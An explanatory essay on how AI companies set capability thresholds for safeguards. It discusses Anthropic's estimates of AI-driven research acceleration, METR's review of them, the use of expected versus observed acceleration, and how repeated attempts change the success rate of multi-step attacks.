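Companies use capability thresholds to decide when to add safeguards, which turns a gradual and uncertain quantity into a yes or no. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described AI's boost to its research as considerable but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's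 own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

A cut-off at 2 gives opposite results for 1.97 and 2.03, much as multiple-choice grading does for probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51. METR's later confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, was much wider than the gap between 1.97 and 2.03. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

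The answer also depends on what the company measures. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, this would make individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive. Neither number measures how fast the models improve.

Anthropic's policy on accelerated progress applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. In an amended securities filing of November 2026, the company said it had based its conclusion that the threshold was met on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The same evidence might not have been enough under a rule that required observed acceleration. Counting expected acceleration gives more time to prepare, which matters most if the change is sudden. But it relies on the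 company's own forecast, which outsiders cannot check if the evidence behind it is secret.

Research could speed up greatly before AI reached a threshold set at full automation. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go twice as fast. At 80% it would go five times as fast, and at 90% ten times. METR (2026) made a related criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, arguing that it overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

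Pachocki proposes tying the threshold to loss instead. Developers would agree on common limits and not go beyond each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but objects that loss does not depend on RL. A limit between the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 might have held back GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the capability index at about the same loss. Such a limit would also give developers a reason to rely more on RL.

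For some dangers, the relevant score really is all or nothing. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps, and one mistake ruins it:

| Accuracy per step | Success in one attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 35% |
| 95% | 21% | 91% |
| 98% | 55% | more than 99.9% |

Accuracy rises by only five points between the first row and the second, but an attacker with ten attempts goes from probably failing to probably succeeding. If the defender notices the first failed attempt and blocks the attacker, the same improvement raises the chance of success only from 4% to 21%. The skill level at which a model becomes dangerous therefore also depends on the target's defences, and a company that tests only single attempts may set its threshold too high.
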